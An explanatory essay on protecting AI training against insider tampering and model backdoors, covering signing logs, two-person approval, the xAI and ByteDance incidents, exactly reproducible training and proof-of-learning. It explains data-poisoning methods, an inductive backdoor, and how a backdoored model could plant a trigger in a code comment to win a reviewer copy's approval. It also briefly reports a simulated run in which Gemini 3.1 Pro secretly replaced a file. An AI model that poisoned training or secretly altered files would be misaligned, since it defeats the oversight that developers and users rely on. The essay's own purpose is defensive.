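A public log makes false records harder to hide. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, the guide to its signing tool, explains that users can check for proof that a model's signature is in the log. The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, so an insider can't delete or rewrite one undetected if outsiders hold an earlier root. A thief who wants a forged signature to pass this check must log it, and the real owner may then notice a signing they didn't make. Once investigators know when the theft happened, they can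 also list everything signed since.

Laboratories may not want to announce unreleased models in a public log, so they can use OMS with a private log instead. They would then need to send the log's root regularly to an outside auditor, as with a private dataset.

A permanent record under their own name may deter some insiders. It is less likely to deter an intelligence service that has stolen an engineer's login, because the record will be under the engineer's name. Investigators would then need other evidence, such as which machine the login came from, to work out who had really signed.

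## Who should have to approve a training run?

A signed record can identify the engineer who launched a training run, but it doesn't stop that engineer from launching a bad one. A company can prevent this by requiring a second person to approve the run beforehand. Security engineers call the general principle separation of duties, which means dividing powers so that no one person can both make and approve a change.

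### Dividing up a fine-tuning run

At the company that fine-tunes a model on tax law, a training run involves five roles: proposing the run and writing its configuration, supplying the example conversations, maintaining the filters and the reward signal, launching the run, and releasing the result. The reward signal is a score for each answer, which some kinds of fine-tuning train the model to raise.

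One person can safely hold several of these jobs. An engineer who proposes a run can also launch it, as long as someone else has approved exactly what the engineer launches. Other combinations let one person tamper with the run alone.

| Powers to keep apart | What one person with both could do |
|---|---|
| Supplying data and changing the filter | Write poisoned samples and add an exception that lets them through |
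| Proposing a run and approving it | Train the model on anything |
| Changing the reward signal and choosing the release tests | Reward a bad behaviour and drop the test that would reveal it |
| Writing to the weights' storage and approving the release | Swap the model and approve the swap |
| Working on the pipeline and editing its logs or list of approvers | Delete the evidence or make an accomplice an approver |

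Three people are enough to keep all these pairs apart, if two of them check each other's work and the third looks after the logs and the list of approvers.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve dataset changes, filter updates and model deployments. They also want someone to verify independently, before deployment, that the model matches the authorised checkpoint. The log should record who approved the model, what tests they ran and how it should behave. Without a record of the intended behaviour, investigators may struggle to show that a strange behaviour was unauthorised.

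### Custom and enforcement

A company can rely on people to follow a written two-person rule, or it can have the training cluster enforce it. In the second case, the approver signs a single hash of the code, configuration and datasets. The cluster computes the same hash at launch and won't start the run without a matching approval. If an engineer edits even one setting after the review, the hash changes and the approval no longer counts.

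Two incidents at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, show why the difference matters. Both involved Grok's system prompt, not its weights, so xAI could undo them by editing text. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers missed it. The change may have gone live without needing approval, or a reviewer may have approved it without noticing the line.

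Babuschkin argued that the system had worked, because xAI left its prompts open to users and reversed the change once they complained. But users could spot the change only because anyone can read a prompt, and publishing a model's weights wouldn't help them spot alterations in the same way.

On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt again, according to the company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok began to give answers about "white genocide" in South Africa. This time xAI said that someone had circumvented its existing code review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported. If an employee can circumvent a review, either nothing enforces the review or the enforcement can be bypassed. xAI promised to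 publish its prompts on the code-hosting site GitHub, add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers (IT-Online carried the full list).

Less than two months later, Grok produced antisemitic posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed a code update that fed outdated instructions into the system for 16 hours. Because the change was outside the prompt file, even a strictly enforced review of that file could have missed it. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, asked xAI which of the checks it promised in May it had put in place. An approval rule for training has to cover everything that can affect the result, including helper files and libraries that people may not think of as part of the run.

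### People who can go around the rule

Training runs crash at night, and idle machines are expensive. If the rules leave no quick way to restart a run, engineers will probably find an unofficial one. A company can offer emergency access that expires after a few hours and immediately alerts people outside the team. The run can then continue, while the release gate keeps every checkpoint saved since the emergency from reaching customers until a second person has reviewed what happened.

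Administrators are harder to constrain because they run the machines that enforce the rule. Someone who manages the list of approvers can add a second account and use it to approve their own work. The company should give control of the approval system to people who have no role in training, and should also require two people to approve changes to the list.

Access also has to end when people no longer need it. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes a criminal case in Beijing that shows the risk. In the summer of 2024, a company told an engineer's department three times to move its files to new servers, and said the department would lose its right to use the old ones. On 3 September the engineer logged in to the old servers with his existing password and used the highest administrator rights to delete another team's directory. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, after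 89 terabytes had been deleted, including training material and models. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison.

The company had announced that it was withdrawing his access, but the servers still accepted his password. He destroyed the data openly, whereas someone with the same access rights who quietly altered a few hundred training samples might have gone unnoticed for much longer than 17 hours.

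The rule also has to bind executives who could otherwise override it. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as evidence of what concentrated power without accountability can lead to. A company could require someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as an outside auditor, to sign any override, and could send the auditor a copy of every approval as it happens. Such records would also protect honest executives. After the February incident, Babuschkin said that Musk "was not involved at any point", and outsiders had little evidence beyond his word.

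### The intern at ByteDance

The best-known case of an employee disrupting AI training comes from ByteDance. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August. Its statement, translated in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*, accused him of having "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. ByteDance said its commercial projects and large models were unaffected. It also called some rumours "seriously exaggerated", including claims of losses in the millions of dollars and more than 8,000 affected graphics processors. Asia Financial's *ByteDance Sues Intern For $1.1 Million Over 'AI Sabotage'* repeats those claims.

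An internal notice from November 2024 alleged that the intern, Tian Keyu, had written and altered code to attack his team's training jobs in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). Company insiders told the Chinese news site Phoenix that ByteDance sued partly because he had repeatedly denied responsibility and blamed another intern (凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026)).

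Tian has since admitted part of it. He said he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and that this was wrong, according to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays an October 2026 Bloomberg report. The court found a breach of contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his wages. ByteDance has appealed.

The extent of the interference remains in dispute. In a podcast published on 12 October 2026, Tian said he had asked GPT to write a program that would make the other intern's program stop or stall. He denied competing for computing power and said he had objected to how the intern treated others. Former colleagues replied in a document that the interference affected two projects for four months, including a video-generation project that was strategically important to the company. They also allege that he gave colleagues the openly available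 model PixArt to test and presented it as the result of his own large project. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked the backgrounds of the three people who signed the document and found support for its authenticity, but that doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

Even by Tian's account, an intern could interfere with a colleague's training job without anyone's agreement. Requiring approval to launch a job would not have prevented this if he could access the job while it was running. The machines must prevent users from accessing each other's jobs, and any exception should need the same approval as a new run. If the allegation about PixArt is true, the incident was a small model swap, which a colleague could have exposed by asking for a signed training record.

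### What the second person has to read

An approver can't judge a fine-tuning run from a request to "improve the tax answers" alone. They need to see the changes to the code and configuration, the differences between the old and new datasets, the sampling weights, and test results from before and after.

Sampling weights, which are easy to overlook, set how often the run draws from each source of data. Suppose a source of 100,000 documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a run draws a million samples. At a sampling weight of 1%, about 10,000 samples come from that source, and about 25 of them are poisoned. An attacker can increase that to about 250 by raising the weight to 10%, which takes changing one number in a configuration file and doesn't change the dataset's hash.

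Changes to data are harder to review than changes to code, partly because there is so much to read. A reviewer might get through 40 changed lines of code in ten minutes. Reading 20,000 new conversations at one minute each would take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. The reviewer could read a random sample instead. If 250 of the 20,000 are poisoned and the reviewer reads 200, the chance of seeing at least one is about 92%. But if the reviewer recognises a poisoned conversation only one time in ten, the chance of catching the attack falls to about 22%.

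The other difficulty is that the effect of a training sample depends on the model and on all the other samples, whereas a programmer can usually work out what a line of code does. The extreme case is an inductive backdoor, which a model learns by generalising from harmless-looking samples. In a separate essay, Banerjee describes how researchers created one by training a model to behave like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the evil Terminator from the first film. No sample in the dataset contained the bad behaviour, so a careful reviewer could have read them all without finding it.

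Reviewers can learn more from tests than from reading. They can compare small models trained with and without the new data, which may reveal a broad change in behaviour but will probably miss one that depends on a trigger. Banerjee suggests running the whole training dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, because any trigger in the data will set off the backdoor. He warns that this would be expensive and might require knowing which behaviour to look for. It also works only if the poisoned samples are still in the stored dataset. The expense is a serious objection for pre-training but much less of one for 20,000 conversations. The method would not have exposed the Terminator backdoor unless the year 1984 appeared in the dataset.

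### How much a second signature adds

Suppose that 50 people can propose and approve changes, and each has a 1% chance of being subverted, meaning that they have turned against the company or an attacker controls their account. The 1% is only an illustration. If the chances are independent:

at least one subverted = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%

exactly one subverted = 50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹ = 30.6%

at least two subverted = 39.5% − 30.6% = 8.9%

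If one person can make a change alone, there is a 39.5% chance that the company has someone who could compromise the model. If every change needs two people and honest reviewers catch every bad change, an attack needs two subverted people, and the chance falls to 8.9%.

Honest reviewers don't catch everything, however. Suppose that they miss a well-hidden change nine times in ten. A lone insider then succeeds 90% of the time, and the chance of a successful attack, if each insider or pair tries once, is

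8.9% + 0.9 × 30.6% = 36.4%

The second signature reduces the risk by only about three percentage points. If reviewers missed only one such change in ten, the total risk would be 12.0%. Better review would help more than additional reviewers. If each reviewer had a one-in-ten chance of noticing the change, detection would become more likely than not only with seven independent reviewers, and real reviewers looking at the same innocent-looking files would tend to miss the same things.

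Cutting the number of people with these rights helps even when review is weak. With ten people instead of 50, the chance that at least two are subverted drops to 0.4%, and the chance of a successful attack with the poor reviewers drops from 36.4% to 8.6%. But an intelligence service then knows which ten people to target.

The calculation also assumes that two subverted people can always arrange to work together. If the system picks the reviewer at random from the other 49 people, the accomplice gets a particular change only about 2% of the time. An insider could keep withdrawing and resubmitting the change, with an even chance of drawing the accomplice within 34 attempts, but that many withdrawals should attract attention. The system also has to pick a new reviewer whenever the author edits a change. Otherwise the insider can submit harmless changes until the accomplice is chosen, then add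 the harmful part.

For a state-level attacker, the weakest part of this estimate is the assumption that accounts are subverted independently. An intelligence service that has recruited one engineer may ask that engineer to help recruit another, and one that breaks into the company's login system may control dozens of accounts at once. The true chance that two accounts are subverted could then be close to the chance that one is.

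Even so, a second signature does more against careless or obvious changes than the arithmetic suggests. Anyone required to approve Grok's February prompt could have seen the problem by reading one sentence. Review is also more likely to catch an insider who needs to make many changes. If each attempt carries a 10% risk of discovery, the chance of being caught within ten attempts is 65%. Review offers the least protection against an insider who patiently prepares a single change, such as the test files in xz.

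### Controls against theft and controls against alteration

AI companies' public statements about two-person controls mostly concern the theft of weights. In May 2025, Anthropic activated a stricter set of protections called ASL-3, which it said included two-person approval for access to model weights and tighter management of changes to its systems. The protections were meant to make the weights harder to steal, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for managing the risks of more capable models, excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. OpenAI said in 2024 that access to sensitive resources such as weights required approval from several people. The security levels in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also focus on preventing the weights from leaving the company.

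These measures can prevent theft and still allow tampering. An engineer can add 250 conversations to a dataset without opening the weights file. A limit on how much data can leave the building is a good defence against someone copying a terabyte of weights, but it doesn't stop a poisoned file of a few megabytes from coming in.

Two-person approval protects against tampering only if it covers changes as well as reading. The company would have to require it for any change to the stored weights, datasets, filters, reward signals or release tests. A public promise of "two-party control" is hard to assess unless the company also names the actions that need approval.

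### When an AI agent writes the change

Two-person review assumes that one person writes a change and another reads it, but AI agents complicate both steps. Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who reported that AI had written all of his contributions in December 2025.

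A company should count an agent and the person instructing it as one party, and require approval from someone else. If the agent counts as a separate author, a subverted engineer could tell it what to write, approve the result, and so satisfy the review rule alone.

That person may be tempted to have an agent do the reading too, since agents can produce code much faster than people can read it. But if the same model writes and reviews the change, both approvals come from the same weights, and whatever is wrong with one copy is wrong with the other. If two people each have an independent 1% chance of being subverted, the chance that both are is 0.01%. For two copies of a model that has a 1% chance of being subverted, it is still 1%. A backdoored model could even put the trigger in a code comment, so that the reviewing copy reads it and approves the change.

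A second copy is still useful for finding ordinary mistakes, especially if it has different instructions and can't see the author's reasoning. A model from another developer is better for catching subversion. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several companies and have employees use them to check each other's work, and a laboratory could likewise use reviewer models from several companies. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same web data, so poison in a popular public source might affect both author and reviewer. Laboratories may also hesitate to show their training code to a rival's model.

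A human should probably give final approval for changes to the training pipeline itself, with models from two developers flagging what deserves attention. The agent's account should be able to propose a change but not launch or release anything. A launch system that required a human signature on each input file's hash would have stopped the simulated run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file.

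### What approval costs

If a team starts 30 runs a day and each takes two hours to review properly, the reviews take 60 hours a day, the full-time work of seven or eight people. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their measures greatly reduce productivity, which deters companies from adopting them, and they call for research into less disruptive versions. Overloaded reviewers are also likely to start approving changes without reading them, so requiring approval for too many runs can weaken the protection that review provides.

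A sensible compromise is to let researchers run small experiments freely but have the release gate reject any weights from an unreviewed run. Only the few runs whose results might reach users or be used to train another model would then need a full review. A researcher whose experiment turns out well would have to submit it for approval and repeat it, which takes more machine time but avoids having to reconstruct what happened in the original run.

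Compartments, which limit what each team knows, can also keep reviewers from noticing an attack. Suppose the filter team approves a small exception for documents containing a certain phrase, because an engineer says the filter has been deleting useful tax forms. A month later, the data team approves the purchase of a collection in which that phrase is common. Each decision looks reasonable, and nobody who sees only one of them could tell that together they let poisoned documents into the training data. Somebody therefore has to see the whole pipeline. A company can give a few reviewers permission to read everything and change nothing, but an intelligence service that wanted to learn how the filters work would then have good reason to target them.

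## Can a training run be repeated exactly, and what would that catch?

To check that the machines carried out a training run as approved, a second team can repeat it from the approved data, code and settings, then compare its weights with the first team's. If the training is bitwise reproducible, meaning that repeating it from the same inputs always gives the same weights, bit for bit, the teams only have to compare two hashes. Most training isn't bitwise reproducible, however, so two honest teams using the same data, code and settings will usually end up with slightly different weights.

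### Why honest runs differ

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a limited number of significant digits and round off the rest. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Take 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 in the common 64-bit format:

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) = 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ = 0

At that size the format can store only even numbers, so −10¹⁶ + 1 rounds back to −10¹⁶. Training often uses 16-bit formats, which round much more coarsely.

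Every entry in a matrix multiplication, the main calculation in a language model, is a long sum. A GPU splits the sum among many small processors and combines their partial results, and another type of GPU may split it differently. Even a single GPU can give different answers for the same sum if its processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, identifies this as a common cause of differences between runs. The differences start in the last digits but can grow, because each training step builds on the weights from the previous one.

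Chips also differ in ways unrelated to order. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that some chips round once when calculating a × b + c, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, but NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed can also produce different random numbers on different chips. Many training frameworks have a "deterministic mode", but it guarantees the same result only on the same machine with the same software.

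### What has to stay the same

| What must match | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Random seeds and the method of generating random numbers | The runs start from different weights |
| Order of the data | A step trains on different samples, for example because the second cluster has fewer machines to share them |
| Optimiser state | The same gradient changes the weights by a different amount |
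| Software versions | A library update changes how the GPU splits a sum |
| Order of operations within each chip | The same sum rounds differently |
| Order in which chips combine their gradients | The total gradient rounds differently |

The optimiser is the part of the training program that turns gradients into weight changes. Common optimisers keep running averages of past gradients for every weight, so a second team that restarts from a checkpoint needs those averages as well as the weights. In *REPLAYAUDIT*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) also save the state of the random number generator and the run's position in the dataset and the learning-rate schedule. They warn that leaving any of these out can change the rest of the run even if the saved weights look plausible.

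*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) has an even longer list of what to record in order to repeat a model's answers, including the GPU's driver version and the other requests the machine was handling at the time. A complete record still doesn't guarantee an exact match, because some operations may not be deterministic on any machine, but it helps engineers find the cause when a repeat fails.

### The trouble with near-agreement

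Letting the two sets of weights differ slightly would be much cheaper. But the teams would then need a tolerance wide enough for ordinary rounding errors, and an attacker could hide small changes within it.

Suppose, for illustration, that untampered repeats of a 1,000-step stretch differ by up to 1% of the distance the weights moved, so the teams accept any difference below 1%. If an attacker replaces one sample in each batch of 1,000, or 0.1% of the data, the weights may shift by less than that tolerance. Over the 1,000 steps, the attacker inserts 1,000 poisoned samples, four times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their simple backdoor. Donaghy and colleagues make the same general argument against approximate checks. If the check were exact, replacing even one sample would almost certainly change the hash.

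Another way to get an exact match is to record how the first run rounded its numbers. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed in 2024 that a trainer calculate at higher precision than it needs, round the results, and log the rounding decisions that different hardware might get wrong. The second team then copies those decisions. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that this produces 18 megabytes of rounding data per step for a model with 1.5 billion weights, or about 1.8 terabytes over 100,000 steps. It also argues that rounding errors aren't guaranteed to stay within the extra digits.

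### Fixing the order with RepOps

Arun and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Gensyn, instead wrote a library called RepOps that does the additions in the same order on every supported chip. The GPU can still compute many entries of a matrix product at once, because they don't depend on each other. Only the additions within each entry have to follow a fixed order.

This slows the calculation, though the paper's figures for the slowdown are inconsistent. The introduction gives an overhead of under 30% for large matrix multiplications, while the benchmarks show about 35% on one NVIDIA GPU and 60% to 70% on another. For a Llama model with about a billion weights, training took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and generating text took 58% longer. On the older and smaller T4, training took nearly five times as long. The 2025 version worked only with 32-bit numbers and one GPU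 at a time, whereas large models train on thousands of GPUs, mostly using numbers with fewer bits.

### Finding the step where two runs part

If two teams get different hashes, a referee can use a procedure called Verde to work out which team is wrong without repeating the whole run. The referee needs the agreed model, starting weights and data, but far less computing power than the teams.

Suppose a run has 80,000 steps and each team saved 20 checkpoints, one every 4,000 steps. Both send the referee the hashes of their checkpoints. If the hashes match at step 40,000 and differ at step 44,000, the teams re-run only those 4,000 steps, this time saving a checkpoint every 200. This narrows the disagreement to 200 steps, and two more re-runs narrow it to ten and then to one. In total, each team re-runs 4,210 steps, about 5% of the original training.

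A single step still contains many operations, so each team hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation within it. The referee finds the first one where the hashes differ:

- If the teams performed different operations, the referee checks which one belongs to the agreed model.
- If they used different inputs, the referee checks which input came from the agreed checkpoint or from an earlier operation on which they agreed. A Merkle proof is enough to tie an input to a checkpoint.
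- If the operation and inputs match but the outputs don't, the referee recomputes that one operation.

With 20 checkpoints in each round, the teams always re-run less than 6% of the training. With 100, they re-run less than 1.1%, but storage for a model with 8 billion weights rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

Verde guarantees the right answer only if at least one team is honest. If both teams submit the same false hash, there is no dispute and the referee accepts it. Arun and colleagues therefore want teams that are unlikely to collude or suffer the same fault, as they might if they rented machines in the same data centre. The procedure also identifies the step where the runs diverged, so a laboratory investigating an insider can look up who had access to the cluster at that time.

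### OPEN-1B

In September 2026 Gensyn published the fullest demonstration so far. It trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs in six machines. The run took 80,957 steps and about 28 days of computing. The training program hashed its state at every step and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. Gensyn released the checkpoints, the data and the training code.

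Anyone can repeat a step on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip. A laptop can't run 48 GPUs' worth of work at once, so the audit program does each GPU's share in turn. It adds up the gradients in the same order as the original cluster, updates the weights and compares their hash with the published one. To make this possible, Gensyn made the order of the data independent of the number of machines. It also replaced the usual software for combining gradients, because the order in which that software adds them depends on the cluster.

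The engineers had to restart the run several times, and used the hashes to confirm that the repeated steps matched the earlier ones. An auditor can check different stretches of the run in any order, because each starts from a saved checkpoint. A laboratory could give the roughly 810 stretches to separate groups of machines and finish a full repeat much sooner than the original run. Donaghy and colleagues hope many volunteers will each check a few steps, since a full repeat on one ordinary computer would take far too long. Even one of the six training machines, at its measured speed of about 40,000 tokens a second with hashing on, would need 116 days.

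On one machine, reproducible training with 16-bit numbers was 12.2 times slower than training with standard software. Gensyn reduced the slowdown to 6.8 times on one machine and 5.2 times on six by using 8-bit whole numbers for most of the multiplications. Hashing added about six seconds per step, or 21% of the time on six machines. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate most of that time by hashing on the GPUs.

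Partly because of this overhead, OPEN-1B trained on 400 billion tokens, a tenth as many as the comparable open model OLMo 2 1B. It averaged 25.4 across a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo. The experiment shows that a real multi-machine run can be repeated exactly, but not that a company could afford to do this for a competitive model.

### How much of the cost is necessary?

Gensyn accepted tradeoffs to get matching results from very different chips, which a company with a large stock of identical GPUs may not need. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that text generation on NVIDIA GPUs gave identical results when the GPU model, software, number format, batch and division of work between chips stayed the same. Training is harder to repeat exactly, even on identical hardware, because standard software for computing gradients is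 more likely to add numbers in an unpredictable order.

*DASH* (2026) reports that switching on the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for the attention calculation, can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. Better scheduling made the gradient part of that calculation up to 1.28 times faster. DeepSeek gave each processor in the GPU its own running total, then added the totals in a fixed order. *DeepSeek-V4* calls the overhead of its exactly repeatable software minimal but gives no overall figure. If that is accurate, a large developer can make most of its calculations repeatable with a small fraction of Gensyn's overhead.

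The laboratory also has to pay for the repeat itself:

total cost = ordinary cost × slowdown × 2

Training a model and then repeating the full run would cost slightly more than twice as much as ordinary training at DeepSeek's claimed overhead, about 3.3 times as much at the 67% overhead that Arun and colleagues measured for Llama on an A100, and more than 13 times as much using OPEN-1B's software with hashing on. Few companies will pay even double for their largest pre-training run, so a full repeat is more realistic for fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

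### Thousands of chips

Hardware failures make large runs harder to repeat. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) estimates that a cluster of that size would have a failure every 18 minutes. Stopping and restarting all the GPUs would take up to ten minutes each time, leaving 44% of the time for training. Their system lets the rest of the cluster continue while the failed group recovers, raising the share to 80%.

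As a result, the amount of data in a step depends on which groups were working at that moment. A second team could repeat such a run only if the first logged which groups took part in each step and how the system combined their gradients. That log should be small compared with the checkpoints, but the training software has to be designed to produce it. The first team would also have to log human decisions during the run, such as skipping a bad batch or going back to an earlier checkpoint. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that about 4.5% of computed steps were replays or rollbacks for debugging. An insider could present tampering as a repair, so each of these decisions needs a record and preferably an approval.

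In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate from Google's Gemini team that this could affect training every one to two weeks at their scale. If this corrupts the original run, a second team repeating it on healthy chips would get a different hash even though nobody had tampered with anything.

Developers already repeat some calculations to find these faults. During Gemini 2.5's training, the system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption, which is about one in every 6,700 training steps. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines, and built a deterministic training test to identify such machines. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a check that needs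 less computation, for runs that keep several copies of the weights. The copies should always be identical, so the developers hash them periodically and look for one that differs.

These checks give even developers who aren't worried about insiders a reason to invest in repeatable training, but the checks would miss most tampering. A poisoned batch changes every copy of the weights in the same way, so the copies still match. Repeating a suspicious step with the same poisoned batch also gives the same result, and a careful attacker would avoid producing suspicious measurements.

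Hardware faults also give an insider an excuse. If a repeated run differs from the original at step 40,300, the engineer responsible for the run can blame a bad chip, and may well be right. The laboratory shouldn't have to determine the cause before acting. It can discard everything after the last matching checkpoint and train again from there, which removes the change whether a person or a chip caused it.

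### Reinforcement learning and live tools

Reinforcement learning fine-tunes a model on its own answers, using a reward signal to score them, so the model produces part of its training data during the run. A second team repeating the run from scratch would need its model to write exactly the same answers.

Exact repetition looked nearly impossible until recently, because a model often gives different answers to the same question even when set to always pick the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab explained much of this variation in September 2025, in work summarised by *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). A server handles many requests at once, and the number of requests affects how the GPU divides up its calculations. The company wrote software whose results don't depend on that number, and got identical output from 1,000 runs of a model with 8 billion weights. The first version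 reduced throughput by about 61.5%. Developers of the serving program SGLang cut the loss to about 34%, and worked with another project to make reinforcement learning fully reproducible.

*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) found that splitting a model across a different number of GPUs also changes its output, and prevented this by always adding partial results in the same pattern. *Detent* (2026) claims nearly normal speed for both serving and reinforcement learning. Developers want consistent output for reasons other than detecting tampering, because the program that generates answers and the program that trains on them often compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which can harm learning.

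Training runs that use live tools are harder to repeat. A model learning to act as an agent may search the web, run code or query a database, and a web page can change within minutes. The second team can't regenerate the results the first model received, so the first team has to record them. DeepSeek's system saves each token as the model generates it, mainly to recover from interruptions. It also logs every command the model runs in its test environment, along with the result. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, engineers can use this command log to replay any past session faithfully.

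With such a log, the second team can check that training on the recorded answers and scores produces the published weights. If text generation is also exactly repeatable, the team can feed the recorded tool results to the same model checkpoint and confirm that it wrote the recorded answers. That would expose an insider who inserted 250 poisoned conversations and attributed them to the model, but not one who forged a search result before the system logged it, because the model's answer to the forged result would be genuine. The machine that runs the tool should therefore sign each result when it produces it, using a key that is unavailable to anyone who can change the training run.

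### What a repeat would catch

The clearest use of an exact repeat is to expose a false training record, which a release gate can't detect. If an insider secretly trained on 250 extra samples, a second team that trains on the approved dataset alone would get a different hash. The hash would also differ if the insider had edited the weights in memory at step 40,300, raised the learning rate for an hour, or swapped in weights from another run.

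Repeating the run doesn't catch poisoned samples in the declared data, which is the data the developer has committed to as the input. The second team trains on the same samples and reproduces the backdoor exactly. A repeat run also reproduces the effects of a malicious line in the approved training code or a reward signal that favours bad answers. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude from their scope harmful data that the client has already committed to.

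Donaghy and colleagues' method can detect backdoors from undisclosed data, which they call a first. But they go too far in claiming that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". An auditor would know exactly which 400 billion tokens went into the model but, as Phantom Transfer showed, not necessarily what the model learned from them.

### An independent second team

Having a second team repeat the run exactly could be one of the strongest defences against an insider who tampers during training. An accomplice on the second team could hide the tampering only by making exactly the same change or falsifying the comparison. Each team should send its hashes to an outside auditor before seeing the other's. Otherwise, a bribed or lazy member of the second team could copy the expected hash without training anything.

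The second team also needs its own access to the approved code and its own copy of the data, checked against a root that the auditor holds. If both teams load data from a server the insider controls, the insider can give both the same altered samples. The second team should use separate machines and administrators, and report to a different manager. The auditor should be able to block a release when the hashes don't match, even if the chief executive objects.

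If the second team checks each stretch soon after the first team completes it, it can stop the run within days, before the company has spent months training on altered weights. If it starts only after the release, it can still discover tampering, but users will already have the model.

A state-level attacker might be able to break into both clusters or exploit a flaw in software that both teams use, but poisoning the data before either team received it would probably be easier. Both runs would then produce the same compromised weights, and the matching hashes could make the company more confident in those weights.

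## Can a developer prove which data produced a model?

Repeating a whole training run to check which data produced a model takes at least as much computing power as the original run and requires a copy of all the data. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that a developer could give to a verifier who has far less computing power or isn't allowed to see everything. The evidence should show that the declared data produced the model and that no other data was used.

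### A log that others can replay

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that developers keep a log during training. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to show who had trained it, and companies to be able to check training work that they had sent to other people's machines. The log, which they call a proof-of-learning, contains:

- a checkpoint from every k-th step
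- the index numbers of the samples in each batch
- a signature of those samples, so that the developer can't substitute others later
- the settings, such as the optimiser and learning rate.

The verifier begins with the initial weights. Training normally starts from random numbers, so a statistical test checks whether the logged weights look as if they came from the expected random distribution. In experiments with two small image classifiers, the test detected training after about seven steps in one and after a single step in the other. If a run starts from an existing model, that model needs its own proof. Otherwise, someone could hide a backdoor in a base model and then produce a valid log of the fine-tuning.

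The verifier then replays parts of the run, which means training again from a logged checkpoint on the logged batches. If W is the next checkpoint in the log and W′ is the verifier's own result, the verifier accepts that stretch when

distance(W, W′) ≤ δ

The tolerance, δ, allows for rounding differences between machines. For one of the classifiers, replaying a single step gave an error of about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. Replaying the whole run gave an error of 97%, so the result was barely closer to the original than an unrelated model. Jia and colleagues concluded that nobody could reproduce a full run. OPEN-1B has since shown that developers can do so if they accept the overhead of exact arithmetic.

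To save work, the verifier replays only the stretches of training in which the weights moved furthest, because a forged log is likely to contain sudden jumps. This is a poor way to find poisoned data, because a batch with one poisoned sample moves the weights about as far as any other batch, so the verifier has no particular reason to pick it.

### How forged logs passed

Jia and colleagues claimed that forging a log for someone else's model would take at least as much computing as training the model honestly. A forger who had only the finished weights would have to work backwards to starting weights that look random, and each step back would take at least one gradient calculation.

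Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, found ways to forge logs without working backwards. Their attacks rely on the original proposal's assumption that a forger can modify the training data. In the simplest one, the forger trains an ordinary model for far fewer steps than the real owner did, then adjusts the pixels in the last batch until one training step on it lands within δ of the stolen weights. Researchers use a similar technique to make adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that fool a classifier. The attack can fail if that last step has to cover too large a distance.

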